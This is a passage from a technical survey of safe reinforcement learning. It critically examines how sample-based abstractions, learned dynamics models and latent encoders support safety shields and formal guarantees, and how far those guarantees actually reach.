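A finite abstraction of a continuous system always merges states, because even a narrow range of positions and speeds contains infinitely many states. An expert who knows the equations of motion can calculate how much the merged states differ. Often nobody knows the equations well enough to do this, even though sensors measure every variable in them. Some methods then build a finite abstraction from samples before anyone designs a controller. Others learn a model while the agent trains and check actions against the model as it improves. Systems observed only through images also need a learned abstraction map.

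### Building a finite abstraction from samples

Take a cart on a 10-metre track. An engineer can place the cart anywhere, give it a push of fixed strength and measure where it stops, but has no equation for the result. The engineer does have a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the result changes with the starting point. If two carts start a distance r apart and get the same push, they stop at most L × r apart. Suppose L = 1.2. The method has four steps:

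1. Divide the track into cells, here 0.5 metres long, so that each cell is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe.
2. Take a sample from each cell. In the cell from 4 to 4.5 metres, a cart that starts at 4.2 stops at 5.3.
3. Enlarge the result. The farthest start in this cell is 0.3 metres from the sampled one, so a cart from anywhere in the cell stops within 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 metres of 5.3. That is between 4.94 and 5.66 metres.
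4. Record every cell that overlaps this range as a possible next state. Here there are three, which together cover the track from 4.5 to 6 metres.

In a system without randomness, one sample per cell and action is enough to make the recorded transitions a sound over-approximation. Solving the usual safety game on these transitions then gives a shield.

This procedure would have found the pit in the corridor from a log with no falls, provided the log recorded true positions. The action "right" has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the corridor. If the only recorded try in the cell {6, 7} went from 6 to 7, the cell's other position is 1 away from the start, so the enlarged range extends 1 either side of 7, from 6 to 8, and includes the pit.

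With random disturbances, the same push from the same place can have different results. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, take many samples per cell and don't need to measure the disturbance. If wind pushes the cart, each sample's enlarged range contains every place where a cart from that cell would have stopped in the same wind. Suppose the enlarged range overlaps an unsafe cell in 40 of 1,000 samples and lies entirely inside it in 10 of them. Clopper–Pearson bounds at 95% confidence then put the probability of landing in the unsafe cell between about 0.5% and 5.4%, wherever in its cell the cart starts.

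Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute similar intervals for discrete models, but they must assume that merged states behave alike. The Lipschitz constant replaces this assumption with a limit on how differently the states behave. A model checker then finds the controller with the best worst-case result over all the intervals. Nazeri and colleagues prove that if the intervals are right, the real system meets its requirement with at least the probability that the model checker calculates.

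The method was tested on a simulated car that had to reach a goal without hitting walls. The state was only the car's two coordinates. The experiment used 12 × 12 cells, 121 combinations of speed and steering angle, and 200 million samples. At first the enlarged ranges were too wide to give a useful guarantee. Dividing each cell into four or nine smaller ones for the sampling step narrowed them enough. With the nine-way division, building the abstraction took 72 minutes and computing the controller took less than a second.

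### What the confidence level covers

Nazeri and colleagues state a confidence of 95% for the whole abstraction, which accounts for the chance of unrepresentative samples. They allow each interval an error probability of 0.05/10,000 because the finished abstraction has 8,199 transitions. That count seems too low, because their algorithm computes intervals for all 121 inputs in every small cell and keeps the input whose intervals look best, which favours inputs with lucky samples. To allow for this selection, the 5% has to be divided among all the candidate intervals, of which there are about 23 million. This correction makes each interval only about 30% wider.

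A wrong Lipschitz constant is more serious, and the confidence level doesn't account for it. Suppose there is oil on the track between 4.4 and 4.5 metres, and a cart that starts there slides to 6.7 metres, in an unsafe cell. Starts at 4.2 and 4.45 then lead to results 1.4 metres apart, so the true constant is at least 5.6. If the engineer still uses 1.2 and takes 1,000 random samples, about a fifth of them start on the oil, and the method gives an upper bound of about 23% for the risk. The real risk is 100% on the oil and 0 elsewhere in the cell. This is the same averaging error as in the corridor, but now the wrong bound is reported with 95% confidence. With a single sample from the middle of the cell, the abstraction would omit the transition to the unsafe cell.

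Data alone cannot determine the constant L, because the steepest change between any two samples is only a lower bound on it. Nazeri and colleagues point to methods that estimate L from data, but these require further assumptions about smoothness. A cautious engineer can double the estimate, which also doubles the enlargement. For the start at 4.2 metres, the range would then run from 4.58 to 6.02 metres and overlap four cells instead of three.

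Some systems have no Lipschitz constant. For example, two balls dropped from almost the same height can be moving in opposite directions a second later, because one has just bounced and the other is about to. Their velocities then differ by a large amount, however close together the balls started.

### Scenario optimization and PAC simulation relations

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and groups the methods by the kind of guarantee they give. The table shows the assumptions for systems without randomness.

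| Method | What the engineer must know | Data | Where the abstraction is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario optimization | No equations or constants | Independent random samples | On all but a small share of states, with a stated confidence |
| Lipschitz bound, random samples | A valid Lipschitz constant | Independent random samples | Everywhere, with a stated confidence |
| Lipschitz bound, grid | A valid Lipschitz constant | A sample close to every state | Everywhere |
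| Known structure | For example, that the system is linear | Sometimes a single run | Everywhere |
| Gaussian process | A suitable prior model of the dynamics | Recorded transitions | Usually everywhere with some probability, if the prior is right |

*Scenario optimization* treats the conditions for a correct abstraction as constraints in an optimization problem and enforces them only at N random states. Statistical theory then limits the share ε of all states at which the solution violates them. For a convex problem with k unknowns and a confidence of 1 − β, it is enough to have

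N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + k).

With 10 unknowns, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, this gives about 6,600 samples, regardless of the number of state variables. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 1%, which may be the region where accidents happen, and a controller can steer the system into it on every run. Reducing ε to zero would require infinitely many samples.

Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021), in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, apply similar statistics to each cell. They draw random states from the cell, try an input at each and record only the cells that the samples reach. Their *PAC simulation relation* requires that a transition from a random state in the cell leads to a recorded cell with probability at least 1 − μ. From this they derive that a controller correct on the abstraction succeeds over m steps with probability at least (1 − μ)^m.

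Their example is a simulated ship that has to dock within two minutes without hitting two obstacles. Its state consists of two coordinates and a heading. They used 3,375 cells and 64 inputs, with 23,655 samples for each pair of cell and input, or about 5 billion samples. Building the abstraction took 18 hours. They chose μ = 0.1. The controller acts every 5 seconds, so docking can take 24 steps, and the guaranteed probability of success is then only 0.9²⁴, or 8%. A guarantee of 95% would require about 47 times as many samples.

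Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024), in *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, object that the multi-step guarantee doesn't follow, because it chains samples of single steps. The samples come from random places in each cell, but the controller influences where in a cell the ship arrives. Suppose the list omits a transition that starts from a strip along one edge of a cell, covering 5% of the cell. A random state lies in the strip 5% of the time, but a ship that always enters the cell across that edge could land in the strip every time.

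Coppola and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling whole runs with random starts and random inputs. Their abstract states are short histories of inputs and outputs, and the abstraction allows every transition between histories seen in a sampled run. The statistical bound applies to random inputs, but a controller picks its inputs deliberately, so they multiply the error by the number of possible input sequences to cover any choice. With 4 inputs and 10 steps, there are about a million sequences. Keeping the final error below 5% then requires an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for random inputs, which takes more than 60 million runs at 95% confidence. Guarantees for runs longer than the sampled ones need extra knowledge, such as a Lipschitz constant.

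A Lipschitz constant can also extend the guarantee to the share of states that scenario optimization leaves out. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Symbolic Abstractions with Guaranteed Confidence* (Lavaei and Frazzoli, 2022) enforces the conditions at random states with a margin. If the conditions cannot change by more than this margin between the samples, they hold at every state, with the stated confidence. Lavaei and Frazzoli used the method to keep a DC motor and a jet engine compressor in a safe region indefinitely.

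The drawback is that ε in the sample formula becomes (margin/L)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables and L now limits how fast the conditions change. With a margin of a tenth of L, 10 unknowns and 95% confidence, two state variables require about 2,600 samples, four require 260,000, and twelve require 26 trillion. Samari and colleagues explain that this type of abstraction also requires a system whose runs converge when they receive the same inputs. Cars don't have this property, since two cars that start 10 metres apart at the same speed stay 10 metres apart if their drivers use the pedals identically.

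A *Gaussian process* predicts the next state as a normal distribution, which is narrow near the recorded data and wide far from them. An abstraction can then include every cell within, say, four standard deviations of the prediction. How quickly the distribution widens depends on the kernel, a formula for how similar the results of nearby states should be. A kernel that assumes too much smoothness makes the predicted range too narrow, as does a Lipschitz constant that is too small. If the engineer fits the kernel to data from the clean part of the track, the model will predict a narrow range for the oil patch too. Samari and colleagues note that the gap between a fitted model and the real system is still hard to quantify.

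### Twelve variables instead of four

With 20 cells per variable, a system with four state variables has 20⁴ = 160,000 cells. A drone usually has twelve variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation), which gives 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵ cells. Storing one byte for each would take about 4,000 terabytes. Sampling each cell 1,000 times for a single action requires 160 million samples with four variables, which is feasible in a simulator. With twelve variables, it requires about 4 × 10¹⁸ samples, and a simulator that produces a million samples a second would need about 130,000 years.

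Knowing the structure of the system can make the samples, and sometimes the grid, unnecessary. In a linear system, the next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the state, u is the input, and A and B are fixed matrices. If the measurements are free of noise and the inputs vary enough, a single run can determine both matrices in as few steps as there are state variables and inputs combined. For a drone with 12 state variables and four motors, that is 16 steps. But a drone is only approximately linear, and only while it is close to hovering.

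Monotone systems preserve order. In a simple traffic model, more cars on a road now never lead to fewer cars later. The states reached from a cell therefore lie between those reached from its lowest and highest corners. If the system is deterministic, two samples are enough to bound them without a Lipschitz constant.

*Linear MDPs* apply a similar idea to random transitions. The probability of landing in a set of states C is

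P(C | s, a) = φ(s, a) · w(C),

where φ(s, a) is a list of d known features and w(C) is a list of d unknown numbers. A set C of safe states is a *controlled invariant set* if every state in it has an action that keeps the system inside, which here means φ(s, a) · w(C) = 1. The learner has to estimate d numbers for a candidate set, however many states it contains.

Suppose a model computes a car's chance of staying in its lane as an average of its chances on dry asphalt and on ice, weighted by how much of the road each covers. Only those two chances have to be learned. If a road that is 60% ice is actually as slippery as pure ice, the model underestimates the risk there, and more data won't correct the error. As with unseen transitions in discrete models, samples alone also cannot support a guarantee that holds for unlimited time, because they cannot establish that a probability is exactly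 1.

### Learning equations during training with VELM

The sampling methods require trying actions throughout the state space, including dangerous ones, so Samari and colleagues consider scenario and Lipschitz methods mainly suitable for simulators. An agent that learns on the real system has to start with a poor model and improve it without causing accidents.

VELM (short for "Verified Exploration through Learned Models") describes the environment with a formula. It uses symbolic regression, a search through formulas built from operations such as multiplication and sine, to find one that fits the recorded transitions. For a pole balanced on a cart, the resulting formula stayed close to the real motion even over whole runs. Training then repeats these steps:

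1. VELM adds an error band to the formula. Its width is the largest error the formula makes on the recorded data.
2. A neural network learns the task on this model.
3. An optimizer fits a simpler controller that imitates the network. At each time step, its action is a linear function of the state. A verification tool computes a set that contains every state this controller can reach at that step, and the optimizer adjusts the controller until none of these sets includes an unsafe state.
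4. The network acts on the real system under a shield. The shield permits an action if all the next states that the model allows lie in one of the verified sets. Otherwise, the linear controller takes over for that step. The new data go into the next version of the model.

REVEL combines a neural network with a verified fallback in much the same way, but an expert must write its worst-case model. VELM learns its model, so its proof applies to the real system only if the error band contains every real transition. Setting the band to the largest error observed so far does not ensure this for states the agent has not visited.

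VELM's safety theorem accounts for this with a probability δ that a real transition falls outside the band. The agent is then safe for t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^t, which is 82% for δ = 0.1% and 200 steps. δ is hard to estimate because every update changes the policy, and a new policy can take the agent to states where the formula is less accurate. If future transitions instead came from the same distribution as 10,000 independent recorded ones, the next error would exceed all the earlier ones with a probability of about 0.01%. The theorem also excludes the first policy, which has to act before there are any data.

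The tests covered ten simulated tasks, including cruise control, driving around obstacles and balancing a pole on a cart. The largest was a network of chemical reactions with seven state variables. In one task, the agent's reward was the square of the cart's distance from the centre, but the cart had to stay within 0.9 units of the centre, so the best policy was to keep it close to that limit. Over five training runs per task, there were almost no safety violations after the first controller. The rewards were comparable to those of an agent that learned without safety constraints.

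### SPICE and the limits of a short horizon

VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier system that also checks actions against a learned model. SPICE uses *weakest preconditions*. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition now that ensures, under a given model, that a later state meets a requirement. For a car moving at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d, a simple model might be d′ = d − 0.1v, where d′ is the distance a tenth of a second later. The requirement d′ > 0 then becomes the condition d > 0.1v.

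SPICE learns the dynamics as a neural network, for which exact preconditions are hard to compute. It therefore replaces the network with a linear approximation and derives a condition on the current action that covers the next few steps. At every step, it solves an optimization problem to find an action that satisfies this condition.

Because of the approximation, SPICE can permit an unsafe action even if the neural network has learned the dynamics perfectly. This probably explains why it had many more violations in strongly nonlinear tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

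The short horizon causes another kind of accident. Like the five-step search in Atari games, the check can permit an action that makes an accident unavoidable if the accident happens after the last step checked. VELM's verified sets cover the whole task, so its check of an action also accounts for crashes later in the task.

### A Gaussian-process shield with an expert's fallback

A shield can check whether the agent can still return to a region known to be safe, instead of predicting the whole task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes. It assumes, however, that an expert supplies a linear backup controller and an invariant set of safe states, which the real system never leaves under this controller, whatever the disturbances.

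Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and the backup controller then acted for up to N steps. For each step, the model gives a normal distribution over states, and the shield computes an ellipsoid that contains the likely ones. It permits the action if all the ellipsoids contain only safe states and the last one lies inside the invariant set. The agent trains without a shield inside the learned model, where accidents cause no real harm.

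As in RECREG, the permitted risks add up over the steps, so at 0.01% per step, a run of 1,000 steps has a guaranteed 90% probability of being safe. However, the ellipsoids seem too small for this guarantee because their radius comes from the formula for a single variable. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of that radius leaves out about 0.8% of a normal distribution instead of 0.01%. Many of the omitted states may be safe, so the accident risk is probably lower than 0.8%, but the proof needs a radius about 30% larger.

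The theorem also requires the real distribution of future states to be close to normal and the Gaussian processes to be *calibrated*, meaning their errors stay within their predicted uncertainty. Goodall found that the distributions were roughly normal in most of the tasks. Calibration took some time, and there were violations early in training. The table compares this record with those of VELM and SPICE.

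| System | Tasks | Violations during training | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VELM | Ten, with up to 7 state variables | Almost none after the first controller | The learned formula with its error band, for the whole task. It extends to the real system if the band contains every real transition. |
| SPICE | The same ten, in the comparison with VELM | Far more than VELM | A linear approximation of the learned network, for a few steps |
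| Gaussian-process shield | Ten, with up to 11 state variables | Some early in training, none in the final evaluation | The real system, if the expert's invariant set is right, the model is calibrated and the distributions are close to normal |

Among the methods without violations at the end of training, Goodall's shield earned or tied for the highest reward in seven of the ten tasks, even though two competing methods had the exact equations of motion. Staying safe still meant much less reward in some tasks. In one obstacle course, the shielded agent averaged 4.7, while an agent that learned from penalties averaged 33.4 but was safe only 15% of the time. Without the shield, the agent's own policy was still unsafe after training.

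An expert who can supply an invariant set already knows a lot about the supposedly unknown dynamics. In the largest task, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, which has 11 state variables, is supposed to hop forward. Goodall derived the backup controller for this task from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics, which is a form of privileged simulator access. The robot never fell, but the shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot earned the full survival bonus of 1,000 points and nothing for moving forward.

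## Learning the abstract states themselves

In the methods described so far, an expert decides which facts about a real state the abstraction keeps. A program can also learn this choice from data by training a neural network, the encoder, that maps the full state or a camera image to a short code. All real states with the same code become one abstract state. Learning the abstraction helps when nobody knows which variables matter for safety. But it is hard to tell whether the real states that share a code behave alike, because nobody can list them as one can list the states in the corridor's cell {6, 7}.

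### Bisimulation

A *bisimulation* divides the states into classes whose members behave alike. States in the same class have the same labels, and every action leads from them to each class with the same probability, as in the abstractions of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. A bisimulation also requires them to have the same rewards.

Two states of a continuous system rarely match exactly, so researchers also use a *bisimulation distance*, which is 0 for bisimilar states and at most 1. In its simplest form, it ignores rewards and compares states under one fixed policy. The distance is 1 if the states' labels differ. Otherwise, it is the discount factor γ times the distance between the next states. If the next states are random, the distance between them is the smallest average distance that any pairing of their possible outcomes can give.

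Suppose the robot in the corridor always moves right and γ = 0.99. Positions 7 and 8 have distance 1 because their labels differ. Positions 6 and 7 have distance 0.99 because the robot moves from them to 7 and 8. If the robot always moves left instead, positions 6 and 7 have distance 0 because neither leads to the pit. Merging them is harmless for that policy, but a shield must also account for what would happen if the robot moved right.

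If two states are a distance d apart, their discounted accident probabilities differ by at most d. Discounting weights an accident after t steps by γᵗ.

### A discrete model and a simplified policy

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use this distance to verify agents after training. They start with a trained policy for an environment whose equations nobody knows. They run the policy, record what happens and fit three things to the record:

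- an encoder that turns each real state into a string of bits;
- a transition model and rewards for these strings, which are the latent states;
- a latent policy that imitates the original one but sees only the bits.

If the original policy chooses from a continuous range of actions, the method also learns a small set of discrete ones. The guarantee applies only to the latent policy, so the latent policy must be used in place of the original.

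The labels still come from an expert. The first few bits of every code hold the labels of the real state, so a safe and an unsafe state can never share a code. The encoder is free to use the remaining bits. Nine bits give at most 512 latent states, which a model checker can handle easily.

The main difficulty in training is that the encoder may give almost every state the same code, which makes the transition model easy to learn but useless. When Delgrange and colleagues trained on the task of balancing a pole on a cart and sampled the recorded transitions uniformly, only two latent states remained in use. They prevented this by adding terms to the training objective and gradually phasing them out, and by sampling transitions with rare codes more often.

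*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) describes a second version with a different training objective. This version did not collapse in this way and trained up to ten times faster. It also corrects a flaw in the transition model, which used to predict each bit independently. If a state leads to the goal half the time and to an unsafe state the other half, independent prediction sets the "goal" and "unsafe" bits both to 1 with probability 25% and both to 0 with probability 25%, although neither can happen. The new version predicts each bit given the earlier ones.

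### From measured losses to a bound

Two losses measure how well the model fits. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the model's. The transition loss L_P is the average total variation distance between the real probabilities of the next code and the model's. For a given state and action, this distance is the largest difference in the probability of any set of codes. Both averages are over the states and actions that occur in the long run when the latent policy acts in the real environment.

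In the corridor log, the robot tried "right" 95 times from position 6 and 5 times from position 7. The fitted model estimated a 5% risk of a fall, which is wrong by 0.05 at 6 and by 0.95 at 7. Over these 100 tries, the transition loss is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

A short argument turns L_P into a bound. Let Δ be the average gap between the real discounted accident probability and the model's. A wrong prediction of the next code adds at most L_P to the gap on average, since two probabilities differ by at most 1. Whatever gap exists at the next state adds to this, and its average is again Δ, because the next state follows the same long-run distribution. Everything after the current step counts γ, so

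Δ ≤ γ(L_P + Δ), and therefore Δ ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ).

Delgrange and colleagues prove this bound and similar ones for rewards:

| Average gap between model and environment | Bound |
|---|---|
| Discounted accident probability, or distance based on labels | γL_P / (1 − γ) |
| Distance based on rewards | L_R + γL_P K_R / (1 − γK_P) |
| Discounted return | (L_R + γK_V L_P) / (1 − γ) |

K_R and K_P limit how much the model's rewards and transition probabilities differ between latent states. K_V is the smaller of K_R/(1 − γK_P) and the model's largest absolute reward divided by 1 − γ. The 2023 paper uses a single, simpler bound, (L_R + γL_P)/(1 − γ), for a distance that covers both labels and rewards.

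The bounds rest on three assumptions:

1. The environment is *ergodic*, which means that under any policy it settles into one long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. Tasks that restart after each episode satisfy this. A corridor in which the robot stays in the pit forever does not, because under "always right" the long-run distribution contains only the pit. The bound would then cover only a robot that has already fallen.
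2. Rewards lie between −½ and ½, which engineers can arrange by rescaling if they know the limits.
3. The encoder preserves labels. The reserved bits ensure this, provided the expert's labelling function is right.

An engineer also has to estimate the losses. For L_R it is enough to compare rewards along a run. L_P is harder because a continuous system practically never visits the same state twice, so nobody sees the distribution of results from one state. Delgrange and colleagues instead average 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the code that actually came next. This average is never below L_P in expectation. To get within 0.01 of its expected value with 99.5% confidence, their formula requires about 33,400 steps. (The formula comes from an inequality for independent samples, and consecutive steps of one run are not independent.)

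The estimate can be far too high. If an action leads to one of two codes with equal probability, and the model correctly predicts 50% for each, the transition loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5.

### What the measured losses guarantee

Delgrange and colleagues tested the 2023 version on five standard control tasks with γ = 0.99. For the cart and the lander, "failure" in the table means reaching an unsafe position or angle. For the other tasks, it means missing the goal or the safe region. The last column is the bound on the average gap in discounted failure probability, which is 99 times the transition loss.

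| Task | State variables | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Discounted failure probability in the model | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 3.2% | 39.6 |
| Car in a valley | 2 | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 0% | 37.8 |
| Two-link arm | 6 | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 0.2% | 64.3 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 7.0% | 13.0 |
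| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 3.5% | 53.4 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 39.6 places no limit on the gap between them. Even a transition loss of 0.01, far below any in the table, would give a bound of 0.99. The loss would have to be about 0.0005, roughly 800 times smaller than the pole's, to guarantee that the model is right to within five percentage points. The true losses may well be smaller than these estimates, but probably not by that much. In the 2021 experiments, most transition losses were between 0.2 and 0.6. The formula given by Delgrange and colleagues multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 only when γ is one half, although they wrote that these values themselves limit the gap.

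A smaller discount factor tightens the bound but makes it less relevant. With γ = 0.9, the factor in the bound is 9 instead of 99, but an accident after 50 steps then gets only 0.5% of its full weight. Even γ = 0.99 understates the risk somewhat. If every pole failure came after 200 steps, the discounted 3.2% would mean an actual failure probability of about 24%.

The models are probably much better than the bounds suggest. The latent policies earned about as much reward in the real environment as the original policies. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted return from the starting state with the model's prediction. The difference was 0.04 for the lander and 2.2 to 4.3 for the other tasks, while returns can range from −50 to 50 with the rescaled rewards that the theory assumes. This evidence is useful, but it comes from testing and concerns rewards, and a model can predict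 returns well and still be wrong about rare accidents.

### States that the policy rarely visits

Even if the losses were small enough to limit the average gap to 1%, the model could still be completely wrong in states where the policy spends 1% of its time. A competent policy rarely visits the states next to an accident, so the model could be wrong there.

For single states, Delgrange and colleagues give a much weaker bound. If s₁ and s₂ have the same code, their distance based on labels is at most

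γL_P / (1 − γ) × (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)),

where ξ(s) is the share of time the policy spends in s. If the robot spends 10% of its time at position 6 and 0.1% at position 7, the extra factor is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. In a continuous environment, the share for any single state is normally zero, and the bound is then infinite.

The same problem affects the starting state, where a safety requirement usually applies. If every episode starts in the same state and lasts 200 steps, that state accounts for one step in 200, so the gap there can be 200 times the average. The transition loss would have to be about one in two million to limit this gap to one percentage point.

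The averages also depend on the policy. If the agent keeps learning, it visits different states, and an engineer has to measure the losses again. The method therefore suits verifying a finished policy but does not provide a shield for an agent in training.

### Sampling futures in a latent world model

*Latent shielding* was an early attempt to use a learned latent space to protect agents during training. It simulated the agent's policy in a world model up to 15 steps ahead and checked whether the simulated states were safe. Goodall and Belardinelli extended it in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), where the guarantee assumed a perfect model. Their next method, approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), allows for model errors (*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

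AMBS uses the world model of DreamerV3, which computes a latent state from the current image and a summary of earlier ones. An expert labels real states as safe or unsafe during training, and a network learns to predict from the latent state what a violation would cost. Before each action, AMBS does the following:

1. It simulates 512 continuations in the world model, each 15 steps long, in which the agent takes the proposed action and then follows its own policy.
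2. It adds up the predicted costs of each continuation. Two further networks, called safety critics, estimate the costs after the last simulated step, which extends the check to 30 steps.
3. If at least 99% of the continuations appear safe, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, a backup policy chooses. AMBS trains this policy only to minimize predicted costs.

The threshold includes a margin for error. Under the theorem's assumptions, the estimated share of safe continuations is within ε = 0.09 of the true probability, so an action that passes the test leaves at least a 90% chance of staying safe for the next 30 steps. An agent that took a 10% risk in every 30 steps would have about a 65% chance of an accident within 300 steps.

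Even this modest guarantee takes a lot for granted:

- **An accurate model at every state.** The learned probabilities of the next state may differ from the real ones by at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps checked. Here that is 0.09/30, or 0.3 percentage points. The limit is on the error in each state, including states the agent has never visited, so a small average error is not enough. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and suggest that it may be enough for states relevant to safety.
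- **Enough samples.** With 512 continuations, the theorem gives a confidence of only about 75% for each check. A confidence of 95% would require 911.
- **A complete latent state.** It must contain everything in the past images and actions that helps to determine the real state.
- **Correct cost predictions.** The networks that predict costs, including the critics, have to recognize unsafe continuations.
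- **A working backup policy.** The theorem is about the agent's own policy. When an action fails the test, safety depends on a second policy that AMBS has learned from the same data.

For small environments, Goodall and Belardinelli derive how much data the first assumption requires. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, limiting the error to 0.3 percentage points takes about 11 million tries of each action in each state, at 95% confidence. No such formula exists for images. DreamerV3's training reduces the difference between predicted and observed latent states, but this doesn't show that the difference is below the limit anywhere. The researchers left an empirical test of the theory to future work, even for small environments.

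#### Results in Atari games and Safety Gym

The Atari experiments used five games, with safety rules such as not crashing the car in Enduro and not losing energy in Kung-Fu Master. Each agent had one training run of 10 million steps. The table gives each agent's violations during that run and its best episode score.

| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 | Violations, DreamerV3 with penalties | Violations, AMBS | Best score, DreamerV3 | Best score, AMBS |
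|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

AMBS reduced violations by 97% in Kung-Fu Master but by only 21% in Enduro, where two agents with neither a world model nor a shield had even fewer violations. The higher scores are not very surprising, because most of these rules forbid things that also end or spoil a game. With only one run per game, chance may explain some of the differences. In the later Seaquest comparison with RECREG, which used five runs, AMBS scored slightly lower than DreamerV3, which had no safety rule.

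In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), Goodall and Belardinelli moved AMBS to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that steer towards goals and avoid hazards. The robots saw 64-by-64-pixel images. The fastest route often leads through a hazard, and plain AMBS gave erratic results. The researchers suspect the agent kept steering into the hazard while the shield kept braking, so the robot made no progress. They solved this by adding penalties for predicted costs to the agent's training.

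With the simplest penalty, AMBS had 43% to 63% fewer violations than DreamerV3 with penalties alone, averaged over five runs in each of three tasks. It also earned less reward in all three. In the easiest task, AMBS still had about 9,400 violations in a million steps, compared with 25,000 for DreamerV3. When training continued for 10 million steps, AMBS became unstable with the simplest penalty but was steadier with two more elaborate ones.

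The theorem in the 2024 paper covers continuous states and actions, but it still requires an accurate model at every state. With the Atari settings, it bounds the error at about 0.15 percentage points per step. The same line of work led to RECREG, whose Atari version also samples 512 continuations and has no formal guarantee either.

### Finite abstractions with a convex encoder

A latent model can also be a sound over-approximation if it includes every code that can come next. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) build such a model in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* for a system with a fixed controller. The system must reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one.

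An encoder that reduces 26 variables to 2 has to give many real states the same code. The same action can take these states to different codes, so each code and action has a set of possible next codes. In the corridor, the set for "right" in the cell {6, 7} contains that cell and the pit. The method has to learn such sets from data in which each recorded transition has only one result.

#### Learning sets of next codes

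Reed and colleagues solve this with an extra coordinate c, which stands for what the encoder leaves out. In the corridor, c could be 0 at position 6 and 1 at position 7. The code and c together then determine the next code. During training, a neural network computes c from the full state, and a Gaussian process learns to predict the next code from the current code and c. To predict from the code alone, the method computes the range of next codes over all possible values of c, then widens this range by a bound on the Gaussian process's error.

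The rest works like the grid methods for known variables, except that the cells divide the two-dimensional latent space. A model checker sorts these cells into those from which the system certainly meets the requirement, those from which it certainly doesn't, and those that remain undecided.

#### Why the encoder is convex

Because this encoder reserves no bits for the labels, a safe and an unsafe state can share a code. The method samples points from an unsafe region, encodes them, draws the smallest convex shape around the results and enlarges it slightly. Every cell that overlaps this shape counts as unsafe. The method instead underestimates the goal, keeping only codes that no state outside the goal can have.

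Sampling works here because every encoder output is a convex function of the state. This convexity and some further restrictions on the network ensure that the boundary of an encoded region comes from the boundary of the original region. The restrictions also ensure that the real states that map to each code form one connected set. If the real dynamics are continuous, the possible next codes then form a connected set too, so a single range can describe them without covering gaps between them.

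If the model checker verifies a cell, the resulting theorem guarantees, with a stated confidence, that every state in the domain that the encoder maps to that cell meets the requirement. An average over the states that a policy visits would not guarantee this. The confidence was at least 99.99% in the experiments, and it accounts for the sampling of the regions but not for the possibility that the error bound on the Gaussian process is wrong. That bound requires a valid Lipschitz constant for the real system, and Reed and colleagues also assume enough data to learn c and the dynamics accurately. An oil patch that appears nowhere in the data could therefore invalidate this proof, as it could a proof that uses known variables.

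#### From 26 variables to two

The largest test used a simulated robot that drives around obstacles to a goal. A neural network controls the robot, whose state consists of its position and 24 distance readings. With 20 cells per variable, a grid over all 26 variables would have about 7 × 10³³ cells, while a grid over two has 400. Building the latent abstraction took about an hour and 45 minutes. The model checker verified an average of 48% of the latent space over five trials. Some of the undecided cells were close to an obstacle, and one of these contained starting states of both safe and unsafe runs, so neither "safe" nor "unsafe" would have been correct for the whole cell.

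This example is easier than its 26 variables make it look, because with fixed obstacles the robot's position determines all 24 readings, so two variables are enough to describe the system. A smaller test with three variables, none of them redundant, is better evidence that the method can handle lost information. There the method verified practically the whole latent space, whereas an abstraction learned from data in the original three dimensions could not show that the system ever reaches the goal. Some variables change so slowly that this abstraction could not rule out the system staying in the same cell forever. The encoder avoided this problem by mixing slow and fast variables, so that every state moved visibly.

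In a six-variable version with an obstacle, the method verified 47% of the latent space. It is conservative in this case because the encoded obstacle region also contains codes of safe states, so some runs that were safe in reality passed through it.

Reed and colleagues have so far verified only systems that have a finished controller and no random disturbances. They name noise and the design of new controllers as open problems, and a shield would need at least a way to design controllers. They acknowledge that a convex encoder can represent fewer codes than an unrestricted one. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Latent Safety Filters* that restricting the encoder doesn't help with one that is already trained.

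## Safety information that a learned encoder discards

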